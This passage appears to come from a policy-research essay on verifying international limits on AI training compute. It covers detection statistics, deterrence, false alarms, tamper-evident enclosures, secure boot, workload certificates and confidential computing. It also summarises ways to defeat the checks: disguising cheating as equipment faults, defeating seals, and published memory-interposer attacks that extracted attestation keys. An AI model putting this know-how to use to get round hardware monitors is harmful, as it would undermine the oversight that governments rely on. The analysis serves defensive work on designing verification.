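If a fraction f of the records is false, one random check misses the violation with probability 1 − f. All of k checks miss it with probability (1 − f)^k, so the chance that at least one finds it is

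1 − (1 − f)^k.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting misreporting in 0.1 per cent of records. The number of checks needed hardly depends on whether there are ten million records or ten billion. As a rule of thumb, if a fraction f of the records is false, 3/f checks give a 95 per cent chance of detection. If 40 per cent of the records were false, as they might be in the example of the 40,000 chips, six checks would be enough.

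The formula holds only if the Prover cannot change a record after learning that the Verifier has picked it. A Prover could also put a lot of forbidden work into a few long records, which the Verifier would seldom pick if every record were equally likely to be chosen. Picking records in proportion to the chip time they account for would fix this.

A more serious assumption is that a check always recognises a violation when it lands on one. Let d be the probability that it does. The chance of detection is then

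1 − (1 − fd)^k.

Suppose 1 per cent of the records are false and the Verifier makes 1,000 checks. If a check always recognises a false record (d = 1), the chance of detection is 99.996 per cent. If it does so only one time in ten (d = 0.1), the chance falls to 63 per cent. If d = 0 because the Prover has taken control of the computer that performs the test or can forge its results, the chance is zero.

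The Verifier can make up for a low d with more checks. At d = 0.1, 10,000 checks restore the chance of detection to above 99.99 per cent, but at d = 0 even a million checks would detect nothing. Tamper resistance in a scheme based on detection therefore has to keep d above zero, but need not bring it close to 1.

An average d of 0.1 can also be misleading. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the Prover has found a way to defeat every check, and a 10 per cent chance that every check works. The average d is still 0.1, but the checks all succeed or fail together, so the chance of detection is only about 10 per cent, and extra checks of the same kind do not raise it. Mixing different kinds of test and sending inspectors to take some devices apart would help more.

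### How long detection takes

The same arithmetic applies to time. If the Verifier has a 5 per cent chance of noticing the violation on any given day, its chance of noticing within t days is 1 − 0.95^t, which is 51 per cent after 14 days and 95 per cent after 60.

The forbidden run on 40,000 chips takes 90 days. If governments need 30 days to confirm a finding and act on it, the Verifier has 60 days to notice the run and a 95 per cent chance of doing so. If better algorithms shorten the run to 44 days, the Verifier has 14 days and its chance drops to 51 per cent, even though its equipment is just as good as before. With G at 10 and L at 4, a 95 per cent chance of detection would deter the Prover but a 51 per cent chance would not.

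The Verifier could check more often, but it might gain as much by preparing the response to cheating in advance. If governments had agreed on their procedures and could act in 10 days, the 44-day run would leave 34 days for detection, and the chance of detecting it in time would be 83 per cent.

The delay also includes the time until someone inspects the device. If inspectors visit once a year, a broken seal may prove that a violation took place, but a 90-day training run will usually have finished by the time they see it. Governments could still impose penalties, but the Prover would keep the model.

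### Weak points and extra layers

So far, p has stood for the chance of catching one particular violation. Baker and colleagues argue that a Prover will usually attack the least well-guarded of the four subgoals, so the p in the deterrence conditions is the chance of catching an attack on that subgoal.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) recounts that the IAEA's older inspection system concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite the inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system.

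Baker found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems that states have widely used for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Russian arsenals, or detecting nuclear tests. This is encouraging for verification by detection, but these systems have faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record.

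Extra layers of checks help within a single subgoal, but they help much less if they can fail together. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", which leaves room for shared failures. Three layers that each miss a hidden cluster 20 per cent of the time would all miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time if their failures were unrelated. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the Prover has one method that defeats all three, perhaps because it has recruited the people who maintain them, all three would miss the cluster about 10 per cent of the time, even if each layer's own failure rate were still 20 per cent. A fourth layer with the same weakness would not bring the figure below 10 per cent.

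A layer that depends on people and a layer that depends on hardware are less likely to share a weakness than two kinds of chip from the same factory. Whistleblowers may also expose tampering with the hardware.

### False alarms and deniable faults

Every extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose a Verifier makes 10,000 checks a day and one in 10,000 falsely reports an anomaly. An honest Prover would then set off one alarm a day on average. If the other side treated each alarm as a violation, the agreement would probably collapse within its first week.

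If it learned to ignore them, cheating would become easier. A violation that added three real anomalies a month to the usual 30 false ones would be very hard to detect, since a month without cheating could easily produce 33.

Repeating the check can distinguish random errors from false records with little extra work. A false record would normally fail again. If errors are random, the chance that the same record fails twice by accident is one in 100 million, which at 10,000 checks a day would happen about once in 27 years. Baker and colleagues recommend repeating computations to deal with hardware errors, which are rare. The higher of two estimates they cite is about 30 memory errors per billion hours of device operation, or one every two weeks across 100,000 chips.

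Repetition does not help with errors that are not random. Two chips can add the same numbers in different orders, round differently and get slightly different results each time. The testing software may also misjudge an unusual case. The parties would have to find such faults in trials before the agreement took effect, as Cankaya recommends.

A Prover that knows how often the equipment fails can try to disguise its cheating as failures. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) studies a similar problem in cyberwarfare. In its model, the victim of an attack has only an unreliable signal of who was responsible, and wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it, which encourages the others to attack more. An unreliable sensor might similarly make it safer to cheat on an AI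 agreement, because the more often the sensor malfunctions, the more readily everyone blames it.

To be deterred, the Prover has to fear a finding that other governments will believe, so the relevant probability is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that the evidence convinces them. If the Verifier detects 95 per cent of violations but its evidence convinces other governments in only 70 per cent of those cases, the product is 66.5 per cent, below the 71 per cent needed for deterrence when G is 10 and L is 4.

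Aumann and Lindell avoid the difficulty by defining their protocols so that they may announce cheating only if a participant has really cheated. Other cryptographers have extended the model so that the honest party also receives a certificate of the cheating, which it can publish and nobody can forge to frame an innocent participant. Records signed by the Prover could serve a similar purpose in a treaty. They would show that the Prover made two inconsistent claims, but not whether it did so deliberately.

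### Responding to an ambiguous finding

A Verifier that can only accuse the Prover or stay silent will handle most anomalies badly. Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses that become more burdensome as suspicion grows.

The Verifier can begin by asking the Prover for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, an arrangement that has helped in arms control. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Verifier can investigate the site more intensively, with more samples, more interviews and new tests. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear plant's entire inventory measured again. This is slow and expensive, but the expense gives an honest Prover a reason to keep the monitoring equipment in good order.

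After that, the Verifier can ask for more information than the agreement normally allows. A test that usually returns only "pass" or "fail" might return a few kilobytes. People might read the Prover's declarations, first the Prover's own employees and, in the worst case, foreign inspectors who also read its code. By then the Prover has lost much of the secrecy that made the agreement acceptable.

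In an emergency, the Verifier could demand that the Prover switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, idling 100,000 chips for a week would cost about $34 million, a large loss if the alarm turns out to be a software error. But a pause would also stop any forbidden run, so investigators could take their time without letting the Prover finish, although it would not affect chips that the Verifier has never found.

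Finally, governments can impose part of a penalty, or threaten to impose all of it with some probability. Baker and colleagues suggest this for a Prover that commits a series of small violations and can explain each one away.

Cankaya proposes that the parties also agree in advance on how many faults are normal and treat any excess as suspicious. Such a limit would protect the Prover too, because a malicious Verifier could use deliberate faults to leak information one bit at a time. But a Prover would know how many anomalies it could cause before anyone investigated. The Verifier could reduce this risk by investigating a few faults at random even when the total is within the limit.

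### Violations that detection may not deter

Some critics would say that this misjudges the stakes. If a secretly trained model gave its owner a permanent military or scientific lead, G would be enormous. L might also shrink, because a state with such a lead could ignore sanctions that would have hurt it a year earlier. Detecting the training the day after it ended would be worthless, and seizing the chips would not recover the model.

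For a large training run, the reply is that the Prover has nothing that valuable on the first day, because it has to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. The Verifier can set its alarms well below the amount of computation needed for a decisive model. Other governments may get another chance to catch the Prover when it tries to run the finished model on a large scale. This reply weakens as training gets faster, and it fails for a state that already has the dangerous model and needs only a few chips for a few days. Against that state, only prevention would be enough, for instance through compliance locking, which blocks chips from doing forbidden work.

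A state can also cheat openly. Cochran quotes Marvin Miller on nuclear "breakout", in which a state seizes its own inspected uranium plant and converts it to produce material for weapons. A centrifuge plant can typically reach full production within hours of being converted. A government that no longer minded being caught could likewise expel the inspectors and start a forbidden run on its 100,000 declared chips the same day.

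Verification still gives the other parties a clear warning and an accurate count of the chips. Whether they can use the warning depends on how long the run takes. If it takes 36 days, they would have little time to do more than restart their own projects. If the agreement limited each state to 20,000 chips, the same run would take 180 days. A limit on chips would therefore give the other parties more time to respond, even to a state that no longer cared about detection, but it would also mean giving up most of the legitimate work those chips could do.

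The penalty may be too small even when the evidence is clear. Baker and colleagues mention sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees, and cyber or military attacks. Most of these also hurt the government that uses them, so a violator may reasonably doubt that anyone will use them. The United States and China can each veto action by the UN Security Council.

In a two-sided agreement, the injured party can respond to a violation without anyone's permission by resuming the work it gave up. This threat is credible because carrying it out would often be in the injured party's own interest. But it deters the violator only to the extent that the violator values the other side's restraint. A government that believes it is far ahead, or expects the agreement to collapse anyway, has little to lose. Baker notes that poor verification makes the problem worse by giving each state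 more reason to cheat before the other does.

Early detection makes deterrence less dependent on penalties but does not remove the need for them. If G is 10 and L is only 1, a Verifier that always acts in time must still catch 91 per cent of violations to deter them, and one that always acts too late cannot deter them.

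## Seals, enclosures and other signs of tampering

Random checks are useless once the Prover controls the equipment that performs them. The Verifier therefore needs a way to tell whether anyone has opened or broken into that equipment.

Seals, enclosures and other devices that reveal tampering all depend on a comparison. Someone records a property of the device while it is intact, such as the pattern on a seal or the resistance of a wire, and an inspector or a circuit later measures it again. To get in undetected, the Prover must leave the property unchanged, restore it afterwards or corrupt the comparison.

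| Device | What the installer records | What the later check compares | What a secret attack must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive seal: a label, wire loop or similar without electronics | Its number and appearance, ideally with random marks that are hard to copy | An inspector compares the seal with the record | Open and restore the seal, fit a convincing copy, or get in without disturbing it |
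| Sensing enclosure: a conductive mesh or other sensors around the hardware | Normal readings of the sensors | A circuit inside compares new readings with the normal ones all the time | Keep the readings within the permitted range, or stop the circuit before it erases the keys |
| Key-generating enclosure | Tiny variations in the enclosure's material, which the circuit turns into a key | At each start, the circuit measures the variations and tries to derive the same key | Reach the secrets while leaving the variations almost unchanged, or take the key while the device is running |
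| Physically unclonable function in a chip: a circuit whose output depends on accidents of manufacture | The chip's responses | The same chip's responses now | Copy or predict the responses, or alter another part of the chip |
| Tamper-evident camera | The view and the state of the housing | An inspector examines the housing and the recordings | Open the housing without a trace, or show an intact camera a false scene |

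### Seals and cameras

Passive seals are cheap and need no power, but they reveal tampering only when someone inspects them. Each seal also needs unique features. If the inspector knows only what that make of seal looks like, the Prover can cut the seal off and fit a new one without being detected. The Verifier should keep a record of each seal's unique features somewhere the Prover cannot reach.

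Teams led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos and later Argonne, two US national laboratories, tested seals by trying to defeat them. They found that a practised person could defeat many widely used seals quickly with simple tools, and that more expensive seals were not necessarily better. A seal designed for a treaty might do better than a mass-market one, but the Prover would also have far more money and time than Johnston's teams.

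An ordinary seal gains a mark when someone opens it, and an attacker can hide or repair that mark. Johnston suggested an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds a secret from the start and erases it when opened. To pass the opened seal off as intact, the attacker would have to know the erased secret. Enclosures that erase their keys work on the same principle.

Cameras can cover the time between inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest using tamper-evident cameras, like those of the IAEA, to show whether anyone has removed a chip or interfered with other monitoring equipment. Inspectors would check the cameras on site. Many data centres already have security cameras. But an undamaged camera housing does not prove that the picture is genuine, and the Prover might also work somewhere the camera cannot see. Baker and colleagues class cameras among the supplementary measures, which are too limited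 or too easy to get around to achieve any of the four subgoals alone.

### Enclosures that erase their keys

A sensing enclosure can react to tampering immediately, even when no inspector is nearby. One design wraps the hardware in a mesh of thin conductive tracks, and breaking or displacing a track changes the mesh's electrical properties. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an "anti-tamper radio", which sends radio waves around the inside of the enclosure and measures how they reflect. An opening in the enclosure would probably change the reflections.

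Some commercial hardware security modules, which are small computers built to guard keys, already erase their keys after a breach. In an AI chip, the erased key might be one the chip needs to start up.

Erasing a key protects information well because the key can't be recovered. It is less effective at stopping the Prover from using a chip, since the arithmetic circuits stay intact and would work again if the Prover got around the missing key. O'Gara and colleagues therefore also consider responses that damage the chip. The enclosure could blow fuses that store settings the chip needs to work, or ignite a thin reactive layer that destroys the circuits with heat. Alternatively, an essential part of the chip could be built from reprogrammable circuitry, so that erasing its configuration disables the chip.

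Sensors that need electricity give no protection when the power is off, such as while chips are in transit or storage before installation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a battery inside the enclosure. Because an attacker might wait for the battery to run down, they also suggest a capacitor that stores enough energy to trigger the tamper response when the battery is nearly empty.

That closes the gap, but an honest owner can now lose the keys of a chip nobody has tampered with, because a battery that fails early erases them. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips stay in use for about three years. A lithium cell the size of an AA battery might store 2.6 ampere-hours, enough for an average current of about 0.1 milliamps over that time. The sensing circuit would have to run on that current whenever there was no outside power, or the owner would have to change batteries. To allow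 battery changes, O'Gara and colleagues propose a large battery outside the protected space and a small one inside. Removing the large one would start a delay long enough for maintenance, after which the small one would trigger the response.

### Enclosures that generate the key

A design in which a breach destroyed the key without a battery would be simpler. Manufacturing leaves small differences between enclosures, and a circuit can measure these and calculate a key from them. The installer encrypts the device's secrets with this key. The device does not store the key while it is off, and recalculates it from new measurements of the enclosure each time it starts. If someone has drilled a hole in the meantime, the measurements should differ too much to give the same key, and the secrets stay encrypted.

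O'Gara and colleagues point out that this protects the device while it has no power, but once the device starts, the key is in its memory. The circuit must then switch to watching for intrusion and erase the key if it detects any. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of devices that would sit beside AI chips and check their work, calls this type a mix of tamper-evident and tamper-responsive.

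The enclosure's measurements change with heat and age as well as with tampering. Suppose the circuit turns its measurements into 1,000 bits, and up to 50 of them are wrong on a hot day. The device has to correct at least 50 errors or it will lock out an honest owner. If the designer allows 80 errors to leave a safety margin, an attack that disturbs 25 bits can go undetected even on the hottest day. A smaller margin makes the enclosure more sensitive to tampering, but also to problems with the cooling system.

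This kind of enclosure is easy to confuse with a physically unclonable function built into a chip's memory. When some memory cells switch on, tiny manufacturing differences decide whether each one settles at 0 or 1, and the resulting pattern can identify the chip. Scher and Thiergart rate chip identities based on such a function or on a stored key as highly feasible within one to three years, and warn that ordinary serial numbers will not withstand an adversary. But the pattern depends only on those memory cells, so the Prover could alter a meter elsewhere on the chip without changing it. An enclosure's key depends on the barrier around all the parts inside, so it also gives some evidence of whether anyone has reached them.

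### What a security certificate covers

FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for modules that handle cryptographic keys, defines four levels of physical security. Level 1 requires little more than production-quality parts. At level 2, tampering must leave signs, for example on a seal or coating. Level 3 adds a strong enclosure and circuits that erase unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door. Level 4 requires a protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction, along with defences against faults that an attacker causes with abnormal temperatures or voltages.

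A level 4 certificate is a good sign for a module, but it covers only the parts inside a boundary that the maker defined. It shows that a laboratory checked the module against a list of requirements, not that an intelligence service spent years trying to break in and failed.

Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component that stores keys, despite its high security certification. A hardware security expert told them that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module they had got hold of. This is one expert's recollection, and it does not show how well a mesh withstands drilling. Still, if a small module built only for security can fail against people with small budgets, a certificate is weak evidence that a device would withstand a state.

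It is even weaker evidence about an AI server. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on hardware security concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which use little power, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts. A rack of these chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat.

Heat has to leave the enclosure through pipes or through the wall. Removing 100 kilowatts with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius takes about 2.4 litres per second. Electricity and data also have to pass in and out. A mesh has to stop or bend around every opening, and vibration from a pump or temperature changes in a pipe could disturb the sensors. Small modules have fewer parts that need replacing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest standards similar to levels 3 and 4 of the FIPS series, with additions for side channels and high-performance hardware. A certificate under such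 a standard would be more informative, but the standard has yet to be written.

### How large the enclosure should be

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains that an enclosure could surround one chip, a circuit board, several chips in a tray or a whole rack. A small enclosure needs less cooling, with a single 700-watt chip requiring only about a litre of water per minute under the same assumptions. But it leaves the connections between chips outside, where the Prover can reach them.

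Parts that are easy to separate can be rebuilt into hardware for a different use. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that took consumer graphics cards apart and rebuilt them for AI data centres. They suggest that components could check each other's identities and refuse to work in new combinations. This would help against rebuilding, but an attacker might still tap or alter the signals between the original parts.

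False triggers matter more as the number of enclosures grows. Suppose each enclosure falsely detects a breach once in 1,000 years, which would be very reliable for an enclosure full of hot electronics. If each of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example had its own enclosure, there would be about 100 false triggers a year. There would be about ten during a 90-day training run on 40,000 chips.

With 72 chips in each enclosure and the same failure rate, only about one such run in seven would have a false trigger, but each trigger would affect 72 chips. In either case, the cluster would lose the use of about 100 chips a year on average. If the response destroyed them, the loss would be about $3 million at $30,000 per chip, or 0.1 per cent of the cost of all the cluster's chips. An owner might tolerate that, though a rack-sized enclosure would have more sensors and openings and would probably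 trigger more often. If the response only erased keys, somebody would have to inspect the hardware and install new keys.

Smaller enclosures make repairs easier to monitor. If 2 per cent of 100,000 chips need hands-on work each year, that means 2,000 repairs, or five or six a day. A technician can replace a sealed single-chip unit without opening it, but the Verifier must keep track of the faulty unit, or the Prover could declare healthy chips broken and take them away. With 72 chips in an enclosure, each repair opens a space containing 71 working chips, and someone from the Verifier would have to watch the repair or inspect all 71 afterwards. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an enclosure might prevent developers from reaching chips for maintenance, though they think it may still be worthwhile in some cases.

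### Proposals for AI servers

Most of this equipment is still at the design stage. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that has yet to be designed and manufactured. O'Gara and colleagues report that existing protections have not been tested extensively on the kind of chips that train AI models. They note that such testing may be difficult without help from the chips' designers, and propose starting with reprogrammable chips as substitutes. A test on a substitute could show whether a sensor works in principle, but probably not whether it would survive three years beside a real AI chip.

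A few people are trying to build enclosures sooner. In a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h describes TamperSec, a company that develops physical enclosures for AI hardware. The post claims that its product prevents changes to AI chips at the scale of nanometres and stops attackers from stealing model weights or disabling governance features on the chip. This very strong claim comes from a job advertisement. Scher and Thiergart cite TamperSec as earlier work on chips that lose their capabilities when someone breaks the enclosure, and Cankaya names it as a source of research on side channels.

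An abstract for BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, proposes physical protection for valuable computing hardware, including AI chips. It claims that the design balances effectiveness, cost, reliability and simplicity well enough for immediate deployment in secure computing environments. That may be true for a company worried about thieves, but the relevant test for a treaty would be whether the design can resist tampering by the hardware's owner.

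Cankaya and colleagues list tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips (Happel, 2026) as one of several possible ways to verify how a data centre uses its computers. They chose instead to monitor traffic at the data centre's boundary, which avoids enclosing every chip but assumes that people or sensors are already watching the building. They report that the engineering company Amodo Design is working on network taps and experiments in wiping a computer's memory. These would complement a secure enclosure but not replace it.

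AI companies already have a reason to want tamper-resistant hardware, since it can help protect their models from theft, and their demand could help pay for some of the tamper protection that verification needs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for defending AI systems against the most capable states, calls for tamper protection around the parts of a chip that hold unencrypted data during computation. It also states that the threat models of current commercial chips exclude physical attacks, and that companies need to involve chip makers early because new hardware security features take years to develop. But hardware designed to stop thieves would still need changes before it could resist tampering by its owner, especially if the owner can ask the manufacturer how it works.

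The enclosure also has to be cheap. Cankaya's target is for everything the Verifier installs to cost at most $3,000, and ideally $300, per $30,000 chip. That budget would have to cover the network taps, the sensors and the inspectors' tools as well as the enclosure. Cankaya's list of open research problems includes making tamper-evident enclosures that factories can mass-produce quickly and that can be fitted to existing hardware. Governments already know how to build rooms that prevent secrets from leaking, but Cankaya considers these unsuitable for large-scale deployment, partly because much of the specialised equipment is assembled and tested by hand.

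### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

The guarantees required differ between research agendas, mainly because the things being protected differ. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* finds tamper-evident enclosures useful where inspectors can reach the chips and nobody has to stop misuse immediately. Baker and colleagues take a similar view of enclosures for monitoring devices. They propose routine inspections of a random sample of the enclosures, parts from suppliers the Verifier trusts, and ideally devices that are also tamper-proof.

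For servers that refuse forbidden work, though, Baker and colleagues specify tamper-proofing, as they do for chips that do the same. These servers are meant to deal with hidden clusters. Inspectors can't visit a building that the Verifier has never found, so they would not see a broken seal there. The only visible sign of tampering might be that the server is missing from where it should be.

O'Gara and colleagues prefer preventing tampering to detecting it. They accept that on-site inspections, video and seals can help detect tampering, but argue that inspections can only be so thorough. Ideally, the hardware would stop attacks by itself, so nobody would have to trust everyone with access to it. This would help in a treaty because each side would need fewer foreign inspectors. But it would also mean relying most on the hardware's own defences, which have the least evidence behind them.

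Scher and Thiergart rate "tamper-proof" chips as moderately feasible within one to five years. They use the term for enclosures that destroy a chip's capabilities when someone breaks in, which O'Gara and colleagues would call "tamper-respondent". The difference in wording matters because such an enclosure protects the chip only if its sensors detect the break-in. A Prover that gets past the sensors has a working chip and may leave no sign of the attack.

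### Whether hardware can do without guards

Cankaya wants guards, cameras or sensors to monitor the equipment. He thinks full assurance against a highly capable adversary may never be possible, at least without full knowledge of what the adversary can do. Seals and physically unclonable functions are still a helpful layer in the design, and inspectors check any seals on a random sample of devices.

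Cankaya bases this judgement on research experience and conversations with security experts, and asks readers to object if they disagree. There are good reasons for it. A sensor can detect only a change in something it measures, so the designer has to guess which methods an attacker might use, and a state has a strong incentive to keep its best methods secret. O'Gara and colleagues add that some attacks on hardware are getting easier. Electron microscopes, which can reveal a chip's structure, and ion-beam machines, which can modify a finished chip, are becoming cheaper.

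Chips now have smaller features and more layers, which also helps the defender by making a particular circuit harder to find and reach. O'Gara and colleagues suggest making several protective systems check and trigger each other, so that an attacker cannot study them one at a time. They also suggest using a variety of chip designs, so that a method that defeats one design would work on only a fraction of the chips. If each new generation of chips fixed the old weaknesses, the Prover would have to develop new attacks every few years. A treaty that limited the supply of new chips could weaken this defence by keeping old chips in use for longer.

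The Prover also has to succeed many times. Suppose it has a method that gets through an enclosure without triggering it in 999 cases out of 1,000, and it wants to free 5,000 chips. The chance that no enclosure triggers is 0.999^5,000, or less than 1 per cent. But the Prover should expect only about five triggers, which would not stand out in a cluster of 100,000 chips with 100 false triggers a year. Even with very good enclosures, the Verifier would therefore need skilled people to visit every triggered enclosure and examine it closely enough to distinguish a failed attack from a failed sensor.

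The same calculation is much less favourable for the monitoring equipment. If the Prover can hide its work by taking over 20 monitors, its chance of opening all 20 without a trigger is about 98 per cent. Monitors therefore need stronger protection than the chips they watch. There may be few enough monitors to put them behind locked doors with guards from both sides, or to exchange them at short notice and take them apart in a laboratory.

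The number of chips no longer protects the Verifier if the Prover has practised on replicas and found a method that works every time. This possibility is the best reason to accept Cankaya's view for now. Enclosures still help, because a guard or camera is more likely to catch a Prover that has to work for hours with special equipment than one that only needs to remove a few screws. But a state that signed a treaty relying on enclosures alone would be assuming that its rival had not secretly found a way to defeat them.

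## Security features inside AI chips when the owner is the attacker

An intact enclosure is evidence that nobody has reached the hardware inside, but it doesn't show what that hardware has computed. The most direct record of that would come from the AI chips themselves. Chip makers already include features that control which software a chip starts with, sign statements about that software and hide data from the machine's operator. Baker and colleagues would use these features for the first of their six layers. The Prover's chips would produce *workload certificates*, which are signed records of the code, data and model behind each result. These certificates are difficult to trust because the Prover owns the chips that sign them.

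### A certificate from start to finish

Suppose the state in the earlier example uses some of its chips to train a small translation model and must give the Verifier a certificate for the job.

*Secure boot* is meant to stop a chip from running any system software that the right party has not approved. When the chip powers on, a small program that the manufacturer permanently fixed in it runs first and checks the digital signature on the next piece of software. That piece checks the one after it, and so on until the operating system is running. Approved system software can then make the chip keep records, whatever job its owner gives it.

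The chip's designer normally approves the software. If the Verifier distrusts the designer, Baker and colleagues suggest cancelling the designer's key and transferring its authority to the Verifier. Hardware often lets the owner switch off secure boot, so the Verifier assumes that inspectors would notice if the Prover had disabled or bypassed it. The Verifier also assumes that the approved software has no flaws the Prover can exploit later. A flaw in the first program to run is especially serious because no update can fix it.

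As the software loads, the chip *measures* it by computing a fingerprint of each piece. The Verifier compares these fingerprints with reference values for the approved versions. The designer normally supplies those values also, so two distrustful governments might have to create their own by jointly starting an approved copy of the software on equipment that keeps the Prover's code private. Even then, firmware (the low-level software built into a device) helps measure itself, so a malicious version could report the fingerprint of a clean one. Baker and colleagues think inspectors may need to take some chips apart and scan the memory that stores the firmware.

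A fingerprint taken at start-up does not cover what happens afterwards, when the software can still change. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful check as evidence that a system "was launched with the approved software state". In *GPUBreach* (2026), researchers flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics chip and used the errors to tamper with AI models, steal cryptographic keys and gain control of the host processor, though they carried out the full attack on only one chip.

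Baker and colleagues want separate evidence that the approved firmware stays in place. A counter in the chip could count every clock cycle in which that firmware is absent, or the Verifier could query the chip at random times and demand an immediate answer. The queries might require an outside connection, which would conflict with keeping the data centre offline.

The Prover now loads the training job and declares whether it is training or inference and where in memory the model's weights and the data will be. The system software must check this declaration. One clue comes from the weight updates that chips repeatedly pool during training, which should belong to the declared model. But a Prover could disguise its work, for instance by encoding the weights of a forbidden model in output that looks like ordinary translations. The certificate is only as reliable as the software's ability to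 recognise such disguises, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

When the job ends, the chip signs the record with its private key. According to *BOLT* (2025), makers of AI accelerators typically store this key in fuses or permanent memory inside the chip and keep the matching public key. The signature proves that the record came from this chip only if nobody else has the private key. The Prover might have extracted it, or the factory might have kept a copy.

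The Verifier checks a chip's report by sending the chip a fresh random number and testing the signature on the reply. The random number prevents the Prover from replaying an old answer. In the commercial arrangement that *BOLT* describes, the manufacturer performs this check. A Verifier that suspects the manufacturer would have to hold the public keys itself and know that each one belongs to a real, declared chip.

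### Catching a certificate that never arrives

A Prover might hand over valid certificates for its translation models and delete the one for a forbidden model. To reveal such deletions, each chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage that the Prover cannot roll back. If the chips' signed counts total 412 and the Prover supplies 411 certificates, one is missing. This assumes that the storage resists tampering, which is a separate requirement from keeping the signing key secret.

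The certificates can also record how many chip-hours each job used. The 40,000 chips assigned to training supply 86.4 million chip-hours in 90 days. If their certificates add up to 54 million, the Prover has to explain the other 32.4 million, equivalent to 15,000 chips running for the full 90 days. For this check, the Verifier has to know how many chips there are and that they ran almost continuously. It also has to rule out overclocking (running a chip faster than its rated speed), which would get extra work out of every recorded hour. Alternatively, chips could be made to slow down until the Verifier confirms that it has received their certificates, but the system would then restrict chip use as well as record it.

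The Prover could also run part of a job on chips that keep no records. Baker and colleagues suggest having compliant chips check each other's credentials before working together. O'Gara and colleagues propose encrypting the connections between components, which could help establish which chips took part.

All these checks concern chips the Verifier knows about. A hidden cluster produces no certificates that anyone would miss.

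### Why confidential computing trusts the building's owner

*Confidential computing* would make the certificates more useful, though Baker and colleagues do not consider it essential. Chip makers developed it for cloud customers, such as a hospital that rents a server to analyse patient records. Normally, an administrator at the cloud company, or a hacker who has taken over its systems, could read whatever is in the server's memory. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts the hospital's share of the memory using keys that the company's software never receives. Attestation lets the hospital check what is running before it sends any data.

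Intel's versions of confidential computing are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia has extended the protection to AI chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that in servers with Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, encryption covers the links between the processor and the AI chips and the fast links among the AI chips. A customer checks two reports, one from the processor and one from the AI chip, and the AI chip releases its keys only after the check succeeds.

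In a treaty, the Verifier would be in the hospital's position. It could send secret test questions to a model on the Prover's machine and receive only a "pass" or "fail", so neither side would see the other's material. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation. If the Prover could break the protection, it could read the questions in advance and prepare a model to pass the test, or forge the result.

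The hospital still trusts the cloud company to guard the building. This is reasonable, because a company that physically attacked its own servers would gain little and could lose many customers. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. A Prover that wants to break a treaty has much more to gain, and it can attack the chips in its own building.

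Intel and AMD openly acknowledge that their chips' protection against physical attacks is limited. Intel says that the memory encryption in its servers offers "limited confidentiality protection" against attackers with physical capabilities, and does not protect against their altering data or replaying old data. It adds that customers should understand how well the platforms they rely on are physically protected. AMD has also placed physical attacks outside its threat model, according to SecurityWeek. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes a RAND report's finding that the features of Nvidia's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

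Research prototypes often have the same limits. *PAL*M* (2026) presents a system, much like workload certificates, that uses H100 chips and Intel's TDX to attest to properties of large generative models. Its threat model includes a strong attacker who controls all the software on the host machine. But it treats the Intel and Nvidia hardware as trusted and excludes attackers who tap the memory connections or physically swap one AI chip for another, both of which a Prover could do.

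### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

The equipment for tapping a server's memory used to cost about $170,000 by published estimates, so companies that relied on confidential computing could argue that such attacks required a well-funded laboratory. In the autumn of 2025, university researchers in the United States, Belgium and Britain published three much cheaper attacks. Each used an interposer, a small device placed between the memory and the rest of the server. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the *TEE.fail* interposer with second-hand equipment and judged that a hobbyist could do the same.

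| Attack | Hardware | Access needed | Cost | What the researchers obtained | Chip makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel servers with the older DDR4 memory | Physical | Up to $1,000 | Keys that sign SGX attestations | Intel: out of scope, no entry planned in the public catalogue of flaws |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Physical | About $50 | Access to protected memory, for writing as well as reading | Both: out of scope. Intel points to an extra protection in some newer processors |
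| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines; signing keys from a protected AMD environment | Both: out of scope. Intel indicated that no update to the processor's internal code could fix the encryption |

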